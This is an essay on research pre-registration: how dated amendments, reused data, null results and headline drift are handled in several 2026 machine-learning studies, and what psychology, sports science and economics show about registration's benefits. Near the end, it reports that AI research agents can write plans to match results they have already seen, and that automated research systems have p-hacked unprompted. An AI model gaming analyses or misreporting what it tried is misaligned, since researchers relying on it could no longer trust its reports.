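A study with many additions needs a way to track them. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, compared search methods for estimating how likely a structure is to fail. The example comes from engineering rather than interpretability, but few studies document their changes so fully. Yeh froze the plan on 11 October 2026, about 33 hours before the first main run, then changed it through 13 dated amendments. Yeh avoids the word "pre-registration" because the plan was in Yeh's own repository rather than a public registry.

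Yeh sorts the changes by what had happened before each one:

| Change | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Added before any comparison had run | A rule for deciding whether a method had found each way a structure could fail | Pre-specified |
| Routine correction | Two methods removed before they had run | Routine amendment |
| New runs added after results | A test problem with 100 variables | Post-freeze addition |
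| Procedure fixed after results | The method for an equivalence test | Exploratory for results already seen |
| New analysis of old runs | Several checks of why estimates were too low | Post hoc or exploratory |

Yeh calls a test "confirmatory" only if its data were generated after the prediction. Yeh labels two analyses "follow-up" because they used existing runs, even though Yeh wrote down the predictions and pass marks before producing the results. This rule is strict, but it's easy to apply because a reader only has to compare the date of the prediction with the date of the data.

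The rule still has a gap because it lets earlier results influence the choice of problem. Yeh chose the problem with 100 variables because of the first stage's results, but its tests count as confirmatory because the runs were new. In one comparison, a simpler method did better in all four informative cases, two of which came from this problem. Yeh marks those two as post-freeze in the abstract, which lets readers discount them.

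Yeh also put tests on the added problem in the same family as the original tests when correcting for multiple tests. The addition could therefore affect the original verdicts, but only by making the correction stricter, so it didn't help any claim pass.

### A second study after a null result

Sometimes the addition is large enough to be its own study. An experimenter wanted to know whether quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely, affects signs of distress in a small Qwen model. The first study's primary measure, how often the model used an option to leave the conversation, showed no detectable change. On some secondary measures, the model seemed to express more frustration when its weights were stored in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. In August 2026 the experimenter registered a second study on a public forum to look at the model's activations.

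The registration does not change the first verdict, which remains a null result. It fixes the layer, the weights of two probes, the versions of the model and the smallest effects the tests could reliably detect. One probe predicts whether the model will leave the conversation, and the other predicts whether a second model, acting as judge, will give a high frustration score. The primary measure is how much accuracy each probe loses when a compressed version of the model reads the same text as the original. Compression probably makes any probe somewhat less accurate, so the experimenter compares the frustration probe with a control probe that predicts what task the conversation is about.

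The second study also adds a new set of distressing conversations, because 75.5% of the original model's responses in the old set had scored zero for frustration. Revising the conversations until they produce more frustration could easily turn into revising them until they support the hypothesis. To limit this, the experimenter set five targets for the range of scores before the first pilot and ran the pilots only on the uncompressed model. The first pilot missed two targets and the second met all five. The experimenter hadn't yet run any compressed version, so the revisions couldn't have favoured a particular difference between versions.

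Validation showed that a direction in the activations meant to represent distress measured something broader. Its correlation was about −0.05 with frustration alone, but 0.51 with a combined measure of frustration and self-criticism, so the experimenter decided in advance to interpret it as general negative feeling. A direction for refusal scored 0.618, below the threshold of 0.70, so the experimenter treated it as exploratory.

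The registration mostly separates the old and new studies. The new measures have their own names even where they use the same formula as the old ones, and the old distress conversations can be used only for description. But one hypothesis depends partly on results the experimenter had already seen. It predicts that in at least one case the model's activations will change without a matching change in behaviour, or the reverse. The registration acknowledges that for the rate of leaving, only the prediction about the activations could still fail, because the first study had already shown that this rate stayed within a margin of 0.127.

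The pre-registration is less clear about tools that might arrive later. It requires a dated amendment for any change made after data collection begins, before the experimenter collects more data under the new design. This rule sets no deadline for analyzing saved activations, because that analysis needs no new data. An extra sentence could have covered this case by requiring an addendum before anyone runs a new tool on the saved files.

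### Reused data and shared code

A researcher can allow for later tools in her original plan by sealing part of the test data, but this makes the first test less precise. Sealing a third of the 400 answers in the lie-detector study would have widened the probe's interval from ±0.05 to about ±0.06. When new prompts are easy to generate, it is usually better to use all the data in the first test and collect more later.

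If she can't get fresh data, she should say what she had learned from the earlier results. Suppose the new tool reads the same 400 answers as the probe. She knows that the probe scored 0.72 on them, so they probably contain some detectable information about lying, and a score of 0.65 from the new tool would not be surprising. A threshold she sets with this knowledge is a weaker test, even if she hasn't run the tool yet.

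Code can connect the two analyses even when the data are separate. Adding a new tool often means changing the program that loads the model or saves its activations, and such a change could alter the primary result without anyone noticing. Three of these studies guard against this:

- Renor's tests rebuilt the version of the agent without reminders after every code update and compared its files with the originals. In a separate check, all 33 of its requests to the model were the same before and after Renor added the reminder code, apart from random identifiers.
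- Yeh reran four earlier cases with the newer code and got identical results down to the last bit.
- In the quantization study, automatic checks recalculate the first study's published statistics whenever someone proposes a change to the code.

Sometimes the new work exposes an error in the old code. For example, the researcher might discover while setting up the autoencoder that her script saved activations from the wrong token in 30 of the 400 test answers. She should report the correction as a deviation and give the results before and after it. If the correction would turn the probe's failure into a pass, she can freeze the corrected script and run it on the new answers, with a separate entry in the addendum.

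She should also fix the error in the new analysis before running it. If she corrects only the new tool's data, part of its advantage over the probe could come from the correction.

### Missing models and late requests

A researcher may be unable to collect fresh data if a company has withdrawn the model. With an open model, she can avoid this by keeping a copy of the exact weights. Sion, for example, recorded the exact revision of Gemma. If only saved activations remain, she can run the new tool on them, but should label the result as a reanalysis of previously used data. She could also start a new study on a later model, but would have to fit the probe again, because a direction learned from one model's activations has no fixed meaning in another's.

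The same applies to any model that scores the results. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026) used two sessions with language models to judge whether another model had correctly refused to act on weak evidence. Yin did not record which models or versions did the judging, so nobody can apply exactly the same judgement to new answers, even if those models are still available.

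Reviewers may also ask for late additions. A reviewer of the lie-detector paper might ask for a third tool, or for results on a different type of question. Because the researcher didn't choose the analysis, there is less reason to suspect that she searched for one that worked. But the reviewer has read the results and may have asked because of them. The researcher should freeze a rule before running the new analysis and state that it came from a reviewer. It is still a secondary analysis, even if the reviewer believes it should have been the main one.

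Criticism is more useful before the freeze. In the quantization study, a language model reviewed the draft registration and raised concerns about the design. The experimenter added the control probes in response and recorded the change on 21 August, before collecting the main data, so the probes could become part of the primary test.

### Headlines that follow the newer result

A researcher may report the two verdicts separately in the main text but still let the newer one dominate the abstract. Yin froze the plan for one study on 1 September 2026, according to Yin's own record. The study trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse when evidence doesn't support a claim. When the prompt explicitly asked whether a claim held, the untrained model already refused correctly in 75% to 85% of cases, which left little room for improvement. The trained model refused correctly in 100%.

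Yin then relied on a second measure, in which the prompt told the model to act on the claim. Correct refusals rose from 25% to 100%, a gain of 75 points, compared with 15 to 25 points on the other measure. The abstract describes the design as pre-registered and leads with the larger gain, but doesn't mention that Yin added the second measure after the freeze.

The main text is much clearer. A table separates the original plan from measures added later and from explanations written after the data existed. Yin notes that a paper relevant to the design appeared on 3 September, two days after the freeze, so it can't count as one of the reasons for the design. But Yin dates the first group of added measures to 4 and 5 September and the results on the new measure to 4 September, so readers can't tell from these dates alone whether the measure came before its results.

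The effect is too large to dismiss as chance. A control model trained on mismatched answers refused correctly only 5% of the time. But the 40 answers for each model came from just eight templates, so the published intervals are probably too narrow. Yin also has no record showing that the test items were absent from the training data. A registered replication with new templates would be a much better basis for the headline.

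Drift can also happen when every result is null. Renor's abstract opens with the combined count of 47 and 48 tasks, which Renor's plan lists as secondary. This does no harm here because none of the three comparisons found a clear effect, but it would have been misleading if the combined result had been significant when neither separate test was. Yeh's abstract is a better model because it states early that the primary hypothesis was not supported, and it marks later additions where they contribute to a number, such as 22 of 198 runs.

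The researcher with the lie detector could write the first sentence of her results in March, leaving blanks for the score and the verdict. In June she would add a second sentence about the new tool without changing the first.

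## Whether registration improves research, and the objections to it

The researcher with the lie detector now has two frozen plans and two verdicts, and producing them took a lot of paperwork. Whether registration makes findings more reliable is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from sciences that adopted it earlier.

### Positive results in other sciences

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

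The first figure is hard to believe. Suppose a share π of the hypotheses is true, the studies have power P, and a false hypothesis gets a positive result 5% of the time. The expected share of positive results is then

πP + 0.05(1 − π).

With 80% power, the rate of positive results can't exceed 80% even if every hypothesis is true. Either the ordinary papers had very high power and tested almost only true hypotheses, or many failures went unpublished or were turned into successes during analysis. The 44% rate is easier to explain, since with 80% power it would mean about half the hypotheses were true.

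Registered reports combine registration with early peer review and a promise of publication, so this comparison can't show how much registration contributes. Registration alone seems to do less. *The Uptake of Preregistration, and Its Impact on the Proportion of Supported Hypotheses* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports science articles and found a modest difference. In psychology, 193 registered studies had almost the same share of positive results as 193 unregistered studies on similar topics.

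| Comparison | Registered | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, registered reports: first hypothesis supported | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, plain registration: positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Sports science: hypothesis fully supported | 46% | 57% |
| Sports science: hypothesis not supported | 28% | 15% |

Bennett and colleagues call the difference they found negligible because Cramér's V, a standard measure of association, was only 0.07. But V is low partly because few of the papers were registered. With groups of equal size, the same percentages would give about 0.11. Clear failures were also nearly twice as common in the registered papers, which seems important.

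Effect sizes show a similar pattern. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) collected 684 effects from unregistered studies and 89 from registered ones, including registered reports. The median correlation was 0.36 without registration and 0.16 with it. Inflated effects in the unregistered studies could explain this, but so could a difference in subject matter. In the matched psychology studies, the average was 0.36 without registration and 0.29 with it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

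Economists have found that the detail of the plan matters. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examines 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals. The working-paper version reports no meaningful difference between registered and unregistered trials overall, but significantly less p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result) in trials with a complete analysis plan. Many of the registrations had no such plan or were too vague to constrain the researchers.

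### Who chooses to register

These researchers chose whether to register. Those who did may already have been more careful, in which case their results would have been more reliable even without registration.

They may also have tested different hypotheses. A researcher with a doubtful prediction has more to gain from a registered report, because the journal promises to publish the result either way. Suppose half the hypotheses in registered reports are true, compared with 90% in ordinary papers. With 80% power in both groups, the expected shares of positive results are 42.5% and 72.5%, a gap of 30 points without any p-hacking or unpublished failures. This could explain much of the gap that Scheel and colleagues found, but not all of it.

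Selection can also hide a benefit of registration. In the matched psychology studies, the median sample was 216 with registration and 116 without. Larger samples make real effects easier to detect, so an increase in true positives could offset a fall in false positives. Adjusting for sample size didn't reveal a difference, but researchers who register probably differ in other ways that nobody measured.

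### Plans that researchers did not follow

Registration can't do much if researchers depart from their plans without readers finding out. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked papers with a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They found 38 plans but could assess only 27, because four had no clearly identifiable final version and seven lacked basic details, usually the statistical analysis.

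Two of the 27 studies followed their plans on every point checked, and one disclosed all its deviations. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the paper didn't fully disclose. These deviations were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies).

The audit did not separate serious deviations from trivial ones. It counted one study as deviating for recruiting 81 children instead of 80, though the paper disclosed this. The audited studies were also some of the first registered in psychology, and practice may have improved since. But *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* reports that only four papers, 28% of its sample, had followed their plans or disclosed every deviation.

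In sports science, 93 of the 134 registered papers that stated a hypothesis had registered either no hypothesis or a different one. This could explain why registration made so little difference in that field. On this evidence, detailed plans probably help when someone enforces them, but a registration that nobody reads may do very little.

### Six students and a registration form

There is much less evidence from machine learning. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, watched six PhD students use a two-part registration form. Each student had a 90-minute session to build a model that predicted depression in teenagers from their survey answers. The students registered the outcome, data and metrics before training the model, then registered the finished model and any changes to the first part before testing it.

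The registration form influenced some of the students' choices. One student had registered a plan to replace missing answers with the mean, then decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the plan. Others needed reminders to commit to one option. One wanted to register two ways of framing the problem, which would have left the choice between them open until after the results.

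Hofman and colleagues then asked the students what they would do if the model scored worse than expected on the test data. Three of the six described changing the model and using the test data again. Unless they disclosed this, the accuracy they reported would probably be too high, a problem that the form they had just spent about an hour with was meant to prevent.

Five of the students saw benefits in the form. But the study had no comparison group, and its designers were available to correct mistakes, so it can't show whether registration makes reported accuracy more reliable. It does suggest that besides filling in the form, researchers need to understand why the test data are off limits.

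### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* provides a more direct test because it uses two tasks with known answers. In the first, language models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by AI or not. The researchers assumed that none were, since chatbots were not yet widely available. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories. They should have picked the later day about half the time.

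A configuration (a combination of prompt and settings) counted as a hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time. The researchers then checked whether each hack also worked on the next model released.

| Test | Hacks on the earlier model | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 17 (74%) |
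| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Registered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The first two rows include models from before and after the registration. The last row compares GPT 5.4 with Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards. The researchers disclose that the registration hadn't listed GPT 5.4 among the earlier models. Using it didn't make the result look stronger, because all five hacks that worked on the model before it, GPT 5.3 Chat, also failed on Grok 4.20.

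The protocol works by making researchers commit to a configuration before the model exists. It doesn't make models any harder to hack, which is why four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that produced a hack. Of the other two, one gave no usable answers on the food task, so its lack of hacks is weaker evidence. Grok 4.20 had five hacks across the two tasks, but four of them had not worked on GPT 5.4. A researcher who could try every configuration on Grok 4.20 would have found all five, but one who chose a configuration because it worked on GPT 5.4 would not have registered any of those four.

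The 53% threshold for the food task was lenient, because someone answering 100 pairs by coin toss would reach it about 31% of the time. The researchers note that a standard one-sided test would require 59%, which only two of the 44 hacks reached.

The published scores also help show how much of this was luck. On the food task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) were hacks, and 27% of hacks carried over to the next model, so a configuration that had worked once was hardly more likely than any other to work again. On the review task, 12% of combinations were hacks but 26% of hacks carried over, so some configurations probably push several models in the same direction.

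The protocol still worked as intended, because much of what p-hackers exploit is luck. But fresh data on the same model might have removed the lucky hacks just as well. The researchers compared the two approaches only for real effects, and waiting for a new model made no detectable difference to how often those effects were found.

Researchers could weaken the protection somewhat by choosing strategically which configuration to register. In simulations where someone registered the configuration with the strongest result, or the one that had worked most often, at least 60% of hacks still failed. For models from a single company, at least 50% failed, though some of those groups were small.

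In interpretability, the plan would also need rules for choosing a layer and refitting the probe, since a new model might have a different number of layers. Those rules would leave some of the method untested until the model came out.

### Exploration and weak theories

Much interpretability research is exploratory, and someone who trains a sparse autoencoder to see what features it learns may have no prediction to register. The psychologist Rich Shiffrin made a similar argument about building models of the mind. He held that most scientific progress comes from unexpected results, and he opposed the general use of registration.

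In Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art*, two supporters of registration reply that registration doesn't prevent anyone from exploring. They accept that registering may not be worth the time at first, but say that researchers who explore freely can't interpret their p-values and confidence intervals in the usual way. They imagine a researcher whose model explains three phenomena and fails on two others. If she hasn't registered anything, readers can't tell whether she would have mentioned the two failures.

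They also describe a compromise called blinding. In an experiment by Dutilh and colleagues, the analyst chose a statistical model using data in which the main outcome had been shuffled. The analyst could see what the data looked like but couldn't steer the result. An interpretability researcher could similarly shuffle the labels while she writes her code and decides which examples to exclude.

Some research fits registration poorly even with such adjustments. In *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) think registration is probably valuable for controlled experiments and performance benchmarks, but are less sure about design work. One of them, Miriah Meyer, argued that registration could do harm by imposing the values of one kind of research on another. The same concerns apply to building an interpretability tool. But a developer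 who claims that her tool detects lies better than a simple classifier is making a testable prediction, and she has little reason not to register it.

Another objection is that registration can't repair a weak theory or a bad measure. Hofman and colleagues cite Szollosi and colleagues for the view that registration is often irrelevant to the larger problem of weak theory. They also cite Devezer and colleagues, who dispute the rule that reusing data is always bad. For example, seeing the data first does no harm if a researcher would have chosen the same analysis whatever the data showed.

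This objection is correct but incomplete, and interpretability studies provide plenty of examples. Lu's registered correlation passed because of padding, and Zhu and Zhang froze thresholds that their instrument could almost never meet. The best reply is that a frozen prediction can make a weak theory easier to notice. When the prediction in *HiPACE* failed, Zhang and colleagues had to explain whether the theory or the metric was at fault. Without the registration, they could have reported only the replacement statistic that worked.

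That benefit depends on the theory making a risky prediction, because registering a prediction adds little if almost any result would count as support. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the plan came first and also what result would have counted against the theory.

### Speed and the conference calendar

Writing a plan takes time, as two of Hofman and colleagues' students complained, and the burden is relatively larger when experiments are quick. Sion's activations took about ten minutes to collect, and few people could write a good plan that fast. In a competitive field, the delay may also let another group publish first.

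However, plain registration doesn't involve waiting for reviewers. The matched psychology papers spent about as long in peer review with registration (258 days on average) as without it (269 days). Waiting for a new language model takes longer than registering a plan, but the median wait in the next-model study would have been about ten days. Hofman and colleagues add that researchers get better with practice at judging what to specify.

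Registration seems worth the effort for a claim that other people will rely on, such as that a monitor detects deception. Registering every idea that takes five minutes to try would be wasteful. Researchers often don't know which ideas will matter until they have tried them, so a sensible approach would be to explore first and then register a test of the best idea on new data.

Registered reports cause more delay. Gundersen, in an undated column for an online AI magazine, reported that none of the top twenty AI journals offered them. He explained that most AI conferences have one deadline and one round of reviews, which leaves no time to approve a plan, run the experiment and review the results. Authors who want credit for a new idea may also be unwilling to wait.

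Gundersen nevertheless concluded that he couldn't make a case against registered reports. He suggested journals should offer them, and conferences with several review rounds a year could approve a plan in one round and the paper in a later one. Researchers might still miss the final deadline, leaving the conference with an approved plan and no results. The NeurIPS workshops of 2020 and 2021 showed that organisers can run a version of the process, but a workshop is much smaller than a main conference.

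### A registered paper that was not registered

The label "pre-registered" can also lead readers to trust a study that doesn't deserve it. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on whether rigorous methods lead to findings that replicate. Four laboratories had tested 16 new findings using registration, large samples and other safeguards. Protzko and colleagues reported that 86% of replication attempts succeeded, compared with an average of about 50% in earlier projects. They also wrote that they had registered all their confirmatory tests and analyses, including those for the project as a whole.

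According to a blog post by Collins, Bak-Coleman and Devezer found that the registration did not mention the paper's central analysis, which linked rigorous methods to replication, or define a successful replication. There are several ways to calculate a replication rate, so the authors could have chosen one after seeing the results. The journal attached a warning to the paper, then retracted it in 2024. The authors included Nosek and Ebersole, who had also written *The Preregistration Revolution*, so inexperience with registration is a poor explanation for these omissions.

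Collins points out that the case also supports registration, because a real plan would have settled which analysis to use. The public record allowed outsiders to find the problem. But they found it only after publication, and the journal's reviewers had apparently not compared the paper with the registration. If even a paper about good practice can be published without this check, ordinary papers may be too.

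The retraction removes what had looked like some of the best evidence that registration improves replication, but it doesn't show that registration fails to do so. The project also had no comparison group of laboratories working without the safeguards, so even a properly registered analysis couldn't have shown what caused the high replication rate.

### How far to trust the 2026 preprints

The registered interpretability studies of 2026 are weak evidence that registration improves the field. Nobody has compared them with similar unregistered studies, and most haven't been peer reviewed. Merin, Mahale, Richards, Xun and Sion each published alone. When the same person writes the plan, the code and the list of deviations, nobody else can notice a mistake or a convenient change. Several studies also rely on private repositories for their dates, so outsiders can't check those dates.

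The many failed predictions in these studies, like those in Lu's catalogue, are somewhat reassuring because few people would backdate a plan whose prediction failed. A plan's date therefore matters most when its prediction succeeds, and readers should ask for the best evidence of the date in those cases.

Fast experiments make the dates of plans harder to verify. Renor and Shire and Kim both had cases where a plan came five minutes or less before the run or its results. Many of these experiments are quick, so a short gap isn't suspicious in itself, but it leaves little margin for error if a clock is wrong or a timestamp is late.

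AI assistance makes this worse. An AI agent can run an analysis and write a plan to match it in minutes. A researcher who delegates most of the work to an agent may also not know everything it tried, so she could honestly state that she hadn't seen any results even though the agent had already used them. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* cites studies in which automated research systems often p-hacked without being told to.

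There is also no count of how many registered interpretability studies were never published, and many plans are in private repositories that outsiders cannot search. Lu's catalogue is unusually open, but it covers only one researcher's work. In economics, Collins found that researchers had marked as completed only about half of the trials in the American Economic Association's registry that were due to end between 2014 and 2019.

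### What an outside check would need

An outsider would need different evidence for each part of a researcher's account:

| What the outsider wants to know | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the plan came first | A date from a third party, and the start times of the jobs from the company that ran them |
| Whether the researcher followed the plan | The full plan, the frozen code and all the results, compared item by item |
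| Whether the result holds up | The exact model weights, and new test prompts that the researcher has never seen |
| Whether there were other attempts | Every plan she registered, including abandoned ones, and the complete logs of any AI agent she used |

Comparing a paper with its plan takes judgement, because the two often describe the same thing in different words. Claesen and colleagues had two people assess each study independently at first, then sent their findings to the original authors, whose replies led to some corrections. One of Hofman and colleagues' students suggested software that would log each step of data preparation and training. The log would make the comparison easier, though it would miss anything done on another computer.

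New test prompts would probably be the most useful of these checks, and running them takes little compute for many small models. If the truth probe passes on 200 statements that someone else wrote, it matters less whether the researcher backdated her plan. If it fails, the claim doesn't hold up, even if the timestamp is genuine. But new prompts can't reveal abandoned studies or a flaw that affects the old and new prompts alike.

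To test whether registration itself helps, a funder could randomly assign planned interpretability studies to be registered or not, then pay another group to repeat each study's main test on new prompts. If 60% of unregistered claims and 80% of registered ones were confirmed, about 80 studies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The funder would have to count studies that the researchers abandoned, or the same selection problem would return.
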